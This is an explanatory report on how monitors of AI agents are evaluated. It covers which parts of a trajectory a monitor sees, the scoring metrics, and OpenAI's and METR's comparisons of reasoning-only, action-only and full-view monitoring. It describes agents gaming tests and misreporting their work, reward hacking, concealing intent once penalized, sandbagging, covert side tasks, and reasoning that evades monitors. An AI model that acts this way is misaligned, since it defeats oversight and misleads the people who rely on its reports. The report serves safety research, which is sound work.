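# What a reasoning monitor gets to see: tool calls, environment outputs and summarized traces

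## What is in an agent's record and how a monitor is scored

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. People now leave agents to work unwatched for long stretches, so developers have added monitors. A monitor, usually another AI model, reads the record of the agent's work and scores how suspicious it looks. AI companies, outside evaluators and governments already use monitors in training, testing and deployment, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models.

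*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes monitors that review an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. A monitor's view is the parts of the record it is given. Misbehaviour can be obvious in one view and invisible in another, so a claim that a monitor "works" means little unless the reader knows which view it had.

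### How a run produces a record

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the record grows in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The record begins with the model's standing instructions, a list of the tools it may use, a description of which folders it may write to, and the current working directory, followed by the user's request. The model reads all this and writes either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to use a tool, such as a command to print a file. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out the call and appends the result, called the tool output, to the record. The model then reads the whole record again and writes its next tool call. This can go on for hundreds of calls, until the model writes a message to the user instead.

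Most current agents run on reasoning models, which write text for themselves, called the chain of thought (CoT), before they act or answer. The raw chain of thought is this text exactly as the model produced it. Codex does not send the raw text to the user's machine in readable form. In Bolin's example, the entry for one piece of reasoning contains a short summary about adding a diagram to a file and an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt. A reasoning summary is a shorter rewrite of the chain of thought, usually by another model, and many commercial products show it in place of the original.

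An agent's trajectory consists of its instructions, reasoning, tool calls, tool outputs and final answer. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also calls this a "transcript" or "trace", and distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may end the transcript by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A monitor that reads only the trajectory has to infer the outcome from the tool outputs.

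Trajectories also get long, and a model can take in only so much text at once. Codex handles this by compaction, which replaces the record so far with a shorter list of items once it passes a set length. The agent then continues from that list. Monitors have the same limit, and every page they read costs money. The crude remedy is truncation, cutting part of a trajectory before the monitor reads it. Even storing everything can cost too much. In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) imagine a bank whose agents sign up new clients, and call it impractical to log every reasoning step and tool call.

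### One episode in five views

In an invented case, a company's billing code fails a test, which is a small program that checks whether the code gives the right answer. The user asks an agent to repair the refund function so that all the tests pass.

1. The agent opens the code and the test file. A comment in the test file gives the company's rule: refunds round down to the cent.
2. It runs the tests. Eleven pass and one fails. For a refund of 10.345 dollars the test expects 10.34, and the function returns 10.35.
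3. It rewrites a line of the function and runs the tests again, with the same failure.
4. In its chain of thought it writes: "Still a cent off and I can't find where the rounding happens. Changing the expected value would make the suite pass. That isn't really a fix, but passing is what they asked for." Then it changes the expected value in the test from 10.34 to 10.35.
5. It runs the tests. All twelve pass.
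6. It tells the user that it has fixed the rounding bug.

Suppose the monitor gets only the tool calls. It can see the agent open two files, edit the function, run the tests, edit the test and run the tests again. It can also see the change from 10.34 to 10.35, because the text of an edit is part of the call. That change deserves a closer look, but programmers often correct faulty tests, and the tool calls don't show the rounding rule or even that a test had failed.

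Adding the tool outputs nearly settles the case. The monitor has the comment with the rule, so it can work out that the test was right and the function wrong. It also has the two failed runs and the pass that came only after the agent changed the test. It still can't tell whether the agent knew the test was right, because the agent may have overlooked the comment and taken 10.34 for a typing error.

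The raw chain of thought answers that, since before making the edit the agent wrote that it wasn't really a fix. But the reasoning alone shows only a plan, and agents don't always carry out their plans. A monitor that reads the reasoning without the tool calls would have good grounds to flag this run, but it could not confirm that the agent made the edit.

The monitor might instead see a summary of the reasoning, such as "Resolving the rounding mismatch by bringing the test's expected value into line with the function." The summary contains nothing false, but it omits the admission, and what remains looks like routine maintenance. Another summarizing model might have kept the admission, so the monitor's verdict now depends partly on what a third model includes in the summary.

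A record that covers only half the run can be even worse. If the monitor gets only steps 1 to 3, it sees an honest attempt that failed and has nothing to flag. If it gets only steps 4 to 6, it sees the edit and the pass, but not the rounding rule, the earlier failures or the instruction to repair the function. It would probably still flag the run if it had the raw reasoning from step 4. Without that reasoning, the run again looks like a programmer correcting a test.

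Researchers usually call these views action-only (what the agent did), reasoning-only (its chain of thought) and full view (both). The labels don't specify whether "actions" include tool outputs, which matters in the billing example. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, the action-only monitor gets tool calls, tool outputs and the final answer.

Real episodes are less clear-cut than the invented one. The LessWrong post *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability is still an open…* describes a rerun of coding tasks that OpenAI researchers had designed so that no agent could pass the tests without cheating. One task limited the solution to 20 characters, though the reference solution had 456. The agent, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, edited the test file to allow 2,000 characters and then wrote a working solution within the new limit. The post leans towards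 calling this cheating, but concedes that models sometimes argue, somewhat convincingly, that such an absurd limit must be a mistake and that the user just wants concise code.

### Catch rates, false alarms and the threshold

To score a monitor, researchers need runs that they already know are bad or innocent. A common way to get them is to give the agent a side task, which is a hidden second task alongside the ordinary one, and see whether the monitor notices. The catch rate (true positive rate) is the share of bad runs that the monitor flags, and the miss rate is the share it misses. The false alarm rate (false positive rate) is the share of innocent runs that it flags.

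All of this depends on the labels being right, and sometimes they aren't. In the LessWrong rerun, one supposedly impossible task had a limit of 96 characters, scaled down from a reference solution of 1,317. The model found a valid solution of 93 characters. A rule that treated passing the tests as proof of cheating would have mislabeled that honest run, and a monitor that correctly let it through would have been scored as missing a cheat.

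Many monitors give each run a score, say from 0 to 100, and flag the run if its score reaches a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more bad runs but also flags more innocent ones. A catch rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate, since a monitor that flags every run catches all the bad ones. AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen bad run a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 if every bad run scores higher than every innocent one, and 0.5 for random guessing. Because AUROC covers all thresholds, it doesn't give the number of alarms at the threshold a team picks.

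When misbehaviour is rare, most flagged runs can be false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs are bad, and a monitor has an 80% catch rate and a 5% false alarm rate. It flags 8 of the 10 bad runs and about 50 of the other 990, so only roughly one in seven flagged runs contains misbehaviour. Even a monitor with a 99% catch rate and a 1% false alarm rate would produce about ten true alarms and ten false ones on the same runs. Guan and colleagues also warn about this effect, and they score monitors with g-mean², a metric that does not change with the proportion of bad runs.

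Whether 50 false alarms are too many depends on what happens after an alarm. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) note in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a high false alarm rate can be tolerable when the agent can easily generate its step again. It is much less tolerable when a person has to read every flagged run. Srikumar and Nguyen point to cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout.

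OpenAI handles the trade-off by using monitors in layers, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*. The first layer consists of small classifiers that examine the model's internal activity rather than text. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible and accepts some false alarms, since slower, more careful reviewers check what they flag. It also sends on a random 5% of the activity that the first layer has cleared. A check like this is hard to avoid outside the laboratory, where nobody has a list of the bad runs and misses can only be found by looking among the runs that raised no alarm.

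### More evidence, in theory and in practice

Extra evidence never makes an ideal monitor less accurate. Any rule that flags runs based on their actions alone can also be treated as a rule that sees both the actions and the chain of thought but ignores the latter. So the best rule using both must do at least as well as the best rule using only actions, at any fixed false alarm rate. The same is true of adding tool outputs to tool calls, or the second half of a record to the first.

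The argument holds only if the monitor gives each piece of evidence the right weight and the run is the same whatever the monitor reads. If an agent behaves or writes differently because it knows that a monitor reads its reasoning, the two views cover different runs, and the comparison is no longer valid.

Real monitors fail the first condition fairly often. They can be distracted by irrelevant material. The revealing edit in the billing episode is one line, and in a run of several hundred steps a monitor may miss it among the test logs and file listings. The agent's reasoning can also persuade a monitor that an edit is innocent. Suppose the agent had sincerely written that the expected value looked like a leftover from an older rounding rule. A monitor without the reasoning would have to compare the number with the comment in the file, while one with the reasoning may accept the agent's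 explanation without making that comparison.

Human reviewers have a similar weakness, according to an analysis by researchers at Oxford and the organisation SaferAI, reported in Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* (2026). When an agent submits code for review, it also submits its own account of what it did and why, and the reviewer tends to accept that account. The researchers applied hazard-analysis methods from aviation and nuclear power to a generic AI developer pieced together from companies' public disclosures. Their analysis is therefore an argument about where review is likely to fail, and it doesn't measure how often it does. For AI monitors, this can be measured by giving the same monitor the same runs in two views and comparing the scores.

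### Monitorability and faithfulness

Such a comparison scores an agent and its monitor as a pair. Guan and colleagues define monitorability as a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. In their example, an agent reports its reasoning truthfully but in French, and the monitor knows no French, so it can't use any of the information even though all of it is there. A better monitor would raise the score and a terser agent could lower it, even if the other member of the pair stayed the same. The definition doesn't require a chain of thought, and AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) counts actions, outputs and any other available evidence.

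Faithfulness, a different property, is whether the written reasoning reflects the reasoning that produced the behaviour. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues point out in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) that nobody can measure it directly, because nobody can yet fully interpret a model's internal computation as a reasoning process. The chain of thought in the French example is faithful but, for that monitor, unmonitorable. A chain of thought can also be unfaithful but monitorable. Perhaps the billing agent changed the test because its training had rewarded passing test suites, and the sentence about what the user had asked for was only a rationalization. Its chain of thought would then be unfaithful about the motive, but a monitor reading it would still catch the edit.

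Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect the reasoning text to be useful even though it may be unfaithful. On hard enough tasks, a model has to write out intermediate steps, because the text serves as its working memory. On easier tasks, it often writes them out anyway, from habit. The second reason is weaker, and it is the one that applies to the billing episode. Changing one digit in a test takes almost no reasoning, so a monitor can read about the change beforehand only if the agent writes it out from habit.

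How far that reliance is justified depends on the model. In 2025 Emmons and colleagues had an AI grader rate chains of thought from five models for legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether it contains the steps needed to reach the answer). All five scored above 95% on both. The grader saw raw chains of thought from hard problems the models had solved, and the study did not try to provoke evasion, so the result describes default behaviour under good conditions.

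In late 2026, Taylor and colleagues reported that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. OpenAI found a decline in monitorability in its own model GPT-6 Astra, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. When testers told Astra that a monitor was reading its chain of thought, it sometimes wrote much less reasoning, and some of its successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained tool calls but no reasoning text. In those runs, a reasoning-only monitor has nothing to read, and the full view is the same as the action-only view.

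## OpenAI's comparison of reasoning-only, action-only and full-view monitors

### Cheating during a training run

OpenAI's work on this question began when a new reasoning model cheated while being trained on coding tasks. Each task gave the agent a code repository and asked it to add a feature so that all the tests passed, but the agent found ways to pass the tests without building the feature. Researchers call this exploitation of a flaw in a task's scoring "reward hacking". In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues described in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* how they had used another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, to watch for reward hacking during training.

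Two hacks spread to nearly every task. In one, the agent used a bug to leave the environment before all the tests had run. In the other, it raised an error that made the test software skip them. Both were easy to find afterwards with a simple text search, and the researchers used the results to check the verdicts of two monitors, both running GPT-4o with the same prompt. The action monitor read the agent's tool calls and final outputs. The other, which the paper calls the "CoT monitor", had the full view, reading the chain of thought as well. The comparison therefore measures how much the reasoning adds to the actions, but not how well a monitor would do with the reasoning alone.

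| Monitor | What it read | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both hacks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Tool calls and final outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | The same, plus chain of thought | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |
| GPT-4o-mini | The same, plus chain of thought | 17% | 6% | 12% | 83% |

GPT-4o missed 5% of the hacks when it saw the chain of thought along with the actions, and 40% when it saw only the actions. Both types of hack were visible in the code and could be found with a text search, so the action monitor often missed a hack even though it had been shown the decisive line. The reasoning probably helped by explaining what the line was for. The action monitor also caught some hacks that the full-view monitor missed, but so few that they barely show on the paper's chart.

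Precision is the share of a monitor's flags that were correct, and the reported figures understate it for both views. The prompt asked for any kind of cheating, but the answer key covered only two hacks, so correctly flagging a third kind was counted as an error. The full-view monitor found other kinds, such as placeholder code where the tests were weak and expected values copied from the test files. The drop in precision from 81% to 77% is therefore weak evidence that seeing the reasoning led to more incorrect flags.

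Detection also depends on which model does the monitoring. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model shown in the bottom row of the table, read the whole record and caught 12% of the hacks, far fewer than GPT-4o caught from the actions alone. Baker and colleagues suspect that it struggled with the long prompt, because it often gave no verdict. GPT-4o also sometimes detected a hack but excused it. In one published example, the agent had also written some working code, and the monitor concluded that everything was fine. In another, the monitor detected the skipped tests but treated them as covering only optional features.

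In a separate experiment in the same paper, the monitor read only the chain of thought. The agent was a less advanced model that could edit the tests, although its instructions forbade this. The researchers counted a run as cheating if all the tests passed at the end but at least one failed after they undid the agent's changes to the tests. Halfway through training, the monitor caught almost every such run because the agent had become more open about its plans, not because the monitor had improved. In a further experiment, Baker and colleagues penalized the agent whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. The agent kept cheating but stopped stating its intention to do so, and the catch rate fell to almost zero.

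### Three views and three kinds of test

Two hacks in one training run are limited evidence for a general claim. Guan and colleagues provided broader evidence in December 2025 with *Monitoring Monitorability*, which they later presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026. According to OpenAI's summary, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), the work includes 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Some concern cheating and lying, while others concern flattery of the user, bias around gender or race, or ordinary problem-solving in which nothing goes wrong.

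The paper compares a reasoning-only monitor, which sees only the chain of thought, an action-only monitor, which sees only the tool calls, tool responses and final answer, and a full-view monitor, which sees all four. This action-only monitor has more information than the one in the March study, which read tool calls and final outputs. It can also see that a test failed, or what a file contained when the agent opened it. When OpenAI later ran the same suite on a newer model, every monitor also saw the agent's inputs, according to that model's safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

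To score any of these monitors, the researchers need to know the right answer without relying on the monitor, and they have three ways of getting it.

An intervention test changes one thing in the agent's input and checks whether its behaviour changes. For example, the agent might answer a multiple-choice question many times without a hint and many times with a hint that the answer is C. If it chooses C much more often with the hint, the hint must be influencing it, and the monitor has to detect that influence.

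A process test uses a problem with only a few possible solutions. For a mathematics problem, for example, human experts list the theorems that could lead to the answer. An agent that answers correctly has almost certainly used one of them, and the monitor has to find evidence of which steps the agent took.

An outcome-property test checks whether a monitor can detect something that the researchers can establish from the result. For example, if a coding task sets a limit that no program can meet and the task's tests pass anyway, the agent must have tampered with something. Most tests with a hidden side task are of this type.

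### How g-mean² works

The three kinds of test share a score called g-mean². The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, so squaring it leaves the product itself:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate, or catch rate, is the share of bad runs that the monitor flags. The true negative rate is the share of innocent runs that it lets through, or one minus the false alarm rate. A monitor that catches 90% of bad runs and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A monitor that flags everything catches every bad run but clears no innocent ones, so it scores 1 × 0 = 0.

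A monitor that guesses scores at most 0.25. If it flags runs at random with probability *p*, it catches a share *p* of the bad runs and clears a share 1 − *p* of the rest, and the product *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when *p* is one half. A monitor that scores below 0.25 can still be useful. One that catches a fifth of the bad runs and never raises a false alarm scores only 0.20, but every run it flags is bad.

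The more familiar F1 score would be a poor substitute. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and catch rate, and precision depends on how common bad runs are. Suppose a monitor correctly classifies 90% of bad runs and 90% of innocent ones. If 500 of 1,000 runs are bad, it raises 450 true alarms and 50 false ones, and its F1 is 0.90. If only 10 are bad, it raises 9 true alarms and 99 false ones, and its F1 falls to about 0.15, even though it is just as accurate on each kind of run. F1 can also be high for a monitor that can't tell bad runs from innocent ones. If 900 of 1,000 runs are bad, flagging every run gives an F1 of about 0.95.

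This matters because agents misbehave at different rates. With F1, an agent that seldom cheats would look harder to monitor than one that cheats constantly, even if the monitor judged both equally well. The drawback of g-mean² is that it doesn't show which kind of error the monitor makes more often. A score of 0.45 could come from catching 90% of bad runs and clearing 50% of good ones, or from catching 50% and clearing 90%. Few safety teams would treat those two monitors as equivalent.

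Intervention tests need one more step, because nobody can say which individual answers the hint caused. Suppose that the agent chooses C in 20% of runs without the hint and in 80% of runs with it. The hint has added 60 percentage points. So among the runs that had the hint and ended in C, at least 60/80, or 75%, would have ended differently without it. The others might have reached C anyway. The scoring asks only that the monitor flag enough of these runs. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), which uses the same approach, gives the formula:

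catch rate = the smaller of 1 and (share of runs flagged ÷ *R*), where *R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) ÷ *p*₁

Here *p*₁ is the rate of the hinted answer with the hint and *p*₀ is the rate without it. In the example *R* is 0.75, so a monitor that flags 75% of the runs gets a catch rate of 1, and one that flags 60% gets 0.8. The rule becomes very lenient when the hint has little effect. If the hint raises the rate of C from 40% to 42%, *R* is just under 5%, and a monitor that flags one run in 21 gets a catch rate of 1.

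### What the comparison found

OpenAI reported that, in almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought predicted the property in question substantially better than monitors that read only actions and final answers. This includes the reasoning-only monitor, which had no access to the agent's actions.

Chains of thought were also easier to monitor at higher reasoning-effort settings, which make a model think for longer. To test the effect of model size, OpenAI trained a family of models whose training compute spanned a factor of about a hundred, and compared them at equal ability. A small model that thinks for a long time can match a large model that thinks briefly, and the small one was generally easier to monitor. Choosing the small model means using more compute per answer and accepting slightly lower ability, a tradeoff OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". The exact size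 of the tradeoff is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and one of the middle-sized models fell well off the trend.

OpenAI also gave various monitors more time to think about the same agent, and reasoning models generally became better monitors as a result. When o4-mini was the monitor, its score rose faster with extra thinking if it could read the agent's chain of thought than if it could see only the actions and the answer. This is plausible, since a monitor that sees only an edit soon runs out of evidence to think about.

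When an agent's original reasoning reveals too little, a developer can ask it for more. OpenAI tried follow-up questions such as whether the agent had used the hint or had done "something sketchy". The agent still had its earlier reasoning and answer in context, and the monitor read the new chain of thought the agent wrote before replying. Averaged over four OpenAI models, this improved monitorability, most of all when the agent had originally reasoned at low effort. Repeating the question improved it further. The gain was smaller when the monitor saw only the reply. OpenAI concludes that models are not forthcoming with the user but reveal more in their chain of thought.

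These results are preliminary, and OpenAI tried only a few wordings of the follow-up question. Unlike the original record, the agent writes its follow-up answer after the event, in response to a question that may suggest the answer. The method is practical because a developer can use it only on runs that already look suspicious, which limits the extra computation.

The views rank in the same order for newer agents, but the gaps between them have changed. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored lower than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol in the full view and, at most lengths of reasoning, in the reasoning-only view. It scored higher in the action-only view. Monitors with access to the reasoning still did substantially better than those without it, but by a smaller margin. Most of the decline came from short or empty chains of thought. On several tests, including one with hidden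 side tasks and the impossible coding tasks, the two models scored nearly the same when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length.

### Which tests favour the chain of thought

The headline result averages tests that measure very different things, some of which are almost impossible to judge from actions alone.

Process tests are the clearest case of an uneven comparison between views. The monitor has to identify which theorem led to a number, but the final answer may contain only the number, with the working in the chain of thought. Even a perfect action-only monitor would then fail, unless the agent happened to explain its method in the answer. These tests measure whether the agent writes out its steps, which is worth knowing, but an action-only monitor can do worse on them simply because it can't see the working.

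Intervention tests have a milder form of the same bias. The answer "C" looks the same whether the agent worked it out or copied the hint, so an action-only monitor depends on what the agent mentions in its final answer. Part of Astra's higher action-only score came from two intervention tests, one with an encoded hint and one in which a patient offers a self-diagnosis. OpenAI found that Astra's final answers cited the hint or the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. That part of the higher score came from Astra including more of its reasons in its final answers, not from monitors getting better at reading actions.

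These tests can still be useful for safety, because sometimes an agent's reason for acting is what makes the action misbehaviour. An agent that sandbags, meaning it deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities, may give the same wrong answers as an agent that lacks the ability. OpenAI says that actions alone are enough to reveal many severe kinds of misbehaviour, but it uses this example to explain why it also wants to see the reasoning.

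The chain of thought can also mislead a monitor about what influenced the agent. In the system card for GPT-5.5, an earlier model, OpenAI describes runs in which the agent discussed the patient's self-diagnosis warily and wondered whether it was a trap. The monitor reasonably concluded that the agent had not relied on it. Yet over many runs, the agent chose the patient's diagnosis more often when told of it, a pattern that no single chain of thought would have shown. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) considers the possible explanation that an agent may not need written reasoning to follow a hint and so has no occasion to mention it. It derives a stricter version of the score that covers only cases in which the agent needs its chain of thought to reach the answer, and reports failures there as well.

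Reasoning-only monitors are also limited because they cannot see how the run ended. In another GPT-5.5 test, the agent considered the correct diagnosis, rejected it and gave a different one. The monitor often mistook the rejected diagnosis for the agent's final choice and raised a false alarm. OpenAI rewrote the prompt to make the monitor work out the likely final answer first, but this helped only a little. Such cases were rare, and the model still scored 96% on that test. In a test of whether agents get permission before acting, the user sometimes gave approval in a later message, which the reasoning-only monitor never received.

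### Whether the gap holds for misbehaviour

Outcome-property tests give the fairest comparison, because the misbehaviour happens in the actions, where an action-only monitor has a real chance of seeing it. They are also closest to a deployed monitor's task. The March 2025 study is effectively such a test, and giving the monitor the reasoning raised the catch rate from 60% to 95%. This is strong evidence because the agent cheated of its own accord during real training, but the study covers only two hacks and an early monitor with a simple prompt.

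Other researchers' results also suggest that seeing the reasoning helps a monitor, but how much it helps varies widely with the task. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) compared monitors with and without the chain of thought on agents that had hidden side tasks. Seeing the reasoning helped when the agent revealed the side task there but left no evidence of it in its tool calls. The paper still uses action-only monitoring as its main method because reasoning may be unavailable or unfaithful. *Stress Testing Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Against Covert Misalignment* (2026) found that action-only monitoring performed close to chance on one set of side tasks but was informative on a related set, in which agents operate a computer through low-level commands that expose risky actions directly.

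Seeing the chain of thought therefore helps a monitor most when an action could be innocent, and least when the action is plainly destructive. The average advantage across the suite depends on how many tests of each kind it contains, so it doesn't measure how many more incidents a company would catch by giving its monitor the reasoning.

The figures for single misbehaviour tests also rest on few bad runs, because a monitor's catch rate can be measured only when an agent misbehaves, and well-behaved agents seldom do. OpenAI reports a result for an outcome-property test if it has at least three bad runs. With three, each run changes the catch rate by 33 percentage points. In the permission test, an apparent difference between Astra and Sol in the action-only view came mostly from two runs that the monitor missed.

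### Flaws in the tests themselves

In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the datasets and the code for the score with *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. They also corrected a flaw in the intervention tests. The original paper had kept every question on which the hint appeared to have a positive effect. But with only 30 runs with the hint and 30 without, a hint that does nothing will appear to have a positive effect about half the time by chance. Many such questions therefore stayed in the test, and monitors scored lower for failing to detect an influence that didn't exist.

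Using the same runs to select questions with large effects and to score them would bias the score, because some of those effects are large by luck. The new method instead uses 60% of each question's runs to decide whether the effect is clearly larger than chance would explain, and the other 40% to calculate the score. If fewer than 10% of the questions pass, OpenAI doesn't report a result.

The correction changed one of the paper's findings. Scores on the sandbagging test had appeared to fall late in a long training run, which could have meant that the agent was learning to conceal its sandbagging. But the agent had almost stopped responding to the incentive to sandbag, and the score was mostly noise. Under the new rule, the test has too few valid questions to report from about step 600 onwards. The corrected result supports the paper's wider conclusion that two large training runs had not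 materially reduced monitorability. OpenAI has since stopped using two other tests because of grading problems. In one of them, the monitor and the grader were checking for different things, according to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card.

The stricter rule removes a lot of data, as outside researchers found when they tried the released tests. Their August 2026 LessWrong critique, which also described the 93-character solution to a supposedly impossible task, gave the results for three small DeepSeek models that received hints. Between 19% and 24% of 90 competition mathematics problems passed the filter, as did 16% to 17% of 445 graduate-level science questions and only 3% to 5% of 500 other mathematics problems. The filter involves random draws, and most questions failed in every draw.

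That leaves small samples that differ between models. If a hint sways two models on different sets of questions, their scores come from different tests. The problem is much less serious when comparing views, because the monitors read the same runs of the same agent, so OpenAI's ranking of the views is more reliable than its ranking of models.

The critics' other main finding is that some of the "impossible" coding tasks can be solved, and this does affect the tests that matter most for misbehaviour. OpenAI set the limits by scaling down the length or running time of a reference solution, which makes a task impossible only if that solution was already close to the best. The critics ran an agent based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash 750 times on these tasks, and it passed all of a task's tests in 72 runs. One critic read those 72 runs by hand and found that some contained genuine solutions. In the version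 with tighter running-time limits and an explicit instruction not to cheat, all 14 passing runs contained genuine solutions, so they included no cheating for a monitor to catch.

The monitor's score on the tasks with length limits depended on how the critics counted the remaining runs. It rose by about 17 percentage points when they stopped counting genuine solutions as cheating and also excluded hacks the agent had reasonably justified. On the ordinary running-time tasks, the score was zero under every definition of cheating because the monitor flagged none of the passing runs. A more capable agent would probably find more genuine solutions, so a fixed set of "impossible" tasks is likely to become less reliable as agents improve.

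These labelling errors could make the comparison understate the value of the chain of thought. When an agent honestly finds a very short program, a monitor that reads its reasoning has good grounds to clear the run, but clearing it is scored as an error. An action-only monitor sees only a strangely compressed program that passes an absurd test, and if it flags the run as suspicious, that is scored as correct.

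---

This note is for the editor and is not part of the section. The researcher asked you to confirm use of the OpenAI-hosted PDF of *Monitoring Monitorability* (S5), because the tool had blocked the arXiv copy as "not to be used". I saw no confirmation, so I did not use the PDF here. I based the account of the paper on your brief, OpenAI's summary, the data release, the system cards, the ICML abstract and the LessWrong critique. It therefore lacks the paper's worked examples, its scores by view and effort, and its catch rates on the misbehaviour tests. I can add these if you confirm. Section 1 already uses material from the paper, so your decision affects that section too.

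## METR's test with raw reasoning from GPT-5 and summarized reasoning from Claude

OpenAI could compare views of its own models because it has their raw chains of thought, which outside evaluators seldom get. METR had them for GPT-5 in a test it published in January 2026, in collaboration with OpenAI. The test, called SHUSHCAST, is a prototype that measures how often monitors notice an agent doing a hidden side task. It also included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for which METR had only summarized reasoning. GPT-5's raw reasoning helped the monitors much more than Claude's summaries did. The two agents differed in other ways too, so the summaries may not explain the gap.

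### Six main tasks and nine side tasks

The agent works on a main task and, in the bad runs, also has to finish a side task without alerting the monitor.

The six main tasks come from HCAST, METR's collection of multistep software tasks. The shortest, looking up the number of votes cast in an Austrian election, takes a person about two minutes. Another is working out the structure of a molecule from its formula and a description of its spectrum. Three are versions of one puzzle, in which the agent has to get a small language model to reveal a secret. The longest is an exercise from a machine-learning course. Its length is given as eight hours in METR's task list but four in the main text.

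Eight of the nine side tasks would each take a person three minutes or less. Two are counting exercises, one with a list of seven numbers and the other with a list of 16 items. Two others are copying a line of text into a file and looking up who was Speaker of the US House of Representatives on a certain date. The remaining four involve software: installing a harmless tool, generating an encryption key, installing a library version with a severe known vulnerability, and running a program that searches a Linux system for weaknesses. The ninth task, a puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street, would take about two hours.

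The monitor gets the main task, the transcript and an instruction to judge whether the agent is pursuing anything other than its assigned task. It doesn't get the side task or any indication of whether there is one. The instruction includes examples of what to look for, such as files that seem unrelated to the assignment or backdoors in code. The monitor is also instructed to ignore behaviour that the main task calls for, even hacking, and not to count a refusal as misbehaviour.

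When METR hides the reasoning, the monitor still sees tool calls and their outputs. The published excerpts contain both, and METR notes that one agent made its side task even more obvious by printing part of a file it had just created. This action-only view is closer to the one in OpenAI's December 2025 paper than to the narrower one in the March study.

### A threshold at 5% false alarms

The monitor gives a probability between 0 and 1 that the agent misbehaved. To set the threshold for flagging a run, METR also runs each agent on the main tasks alone and finds the score at which the monitor would wrongly flag 5% of these runs. Each pairing of agent and monitor has its own threshold. In one pairing with GPT-5 as the monitor, the threshold was 0.12, so a run could count as caught even though the monitor gave misbehaviour a low probability.

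METR (2025) had already used this method in an earlier study, after its monitors raised many more false alarms than a comparable Google DeepMind study had reported. The method is noisy because only about six of the 120 innocent runs determine where the threshold falls. Confidence intervals for individual pairings are up to about 10 percentage points wide without this uncertainty, but some widen to about 50 points when it is included. Averaging over several monitors reduces the noise, though the errors don't fully cancel if those monitors' thresholds are set on the same innocent runs.

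### The result and its corrections

The main comparison covers runs in which the agent completed the side task. METR calculated each monitor's catch rate on these runs and averaged the rates across monitors. GPT-5 ran at its high reasoning-effort setting.

| Agent | No reasoning shown | Summarized reasoning shown | Raw reasoning shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52% | Not tested | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 78% | Not tested |

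Raw reasoning raised the catch rate for GPT-5 by 28 percentage points, and summarized reasoning raised it for Claude by 6.

METR's introduction gives a different figure for GPT-5, a gain of over 50 percentage points. METR probably overlooked that sentence when it corrected the results. According to the list of corrections at the end of the post, METR first published catch rates of 39% and 92%, a gain of 53 points. Later in January it changed them to 30% and 88%, a gain of 58 points, and in July 2026 to the present 52% and 80%, a gain of 28 points, which is the figure to use.

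The July correction also lowered Claude's figures, from 80% to 72% and from 85% to 78%. Before the correction, monitors that saw no reasoning caught Claude 50 percentage points more often than GPT-5. The gap is now 20 points.

### Side tasks that leave almost nothing in the actions

Some side tasks are hard for any monitor to catch without the reasoning. In the counting exercise, the agent can count the odd numbers in its chain of thought and then write a single digit to a notes file. The monitor never sees the question, and the actions alone show only an agent making a short note during a long assignment, which agents often do for good reasons.

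The 5% limit on false alarms makes this worse. Suppose 20% of innocent runs contain a similar unexplained number, and the monitor can't distinguish these numbers from the answer to a side task. Flagging all of them would give a false alarm rate of 20%. To stay at 5%, the monitor can flag only a quarter of them, so it catches at most a quarter of the bad runs. A more capable monitor would do no better, because the record doesn't contain the evidence needed to tell the two apart.

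This matches what METR saw when GPT-5 was the monitor. GPT-5 caught nearly every successful run with the Jane Street puzzle or the program that searches for weaknesses. The runs it missed tended to be ones where the agent could do most of the side task in its reasoning and had only a short answer to write down. METR doubts that even a very capable monitor could reasonably be expected to catch some of these. METR wants future versions of SHUSHCAST to separate two abilities that it now mixes. One is getting away with a forbidden change to the environment, which a perfect monitor should in principle always be able to detect. The other is "silent computation", where an agent works something out without an observer noticing, and this may be all that sandbagging requires.

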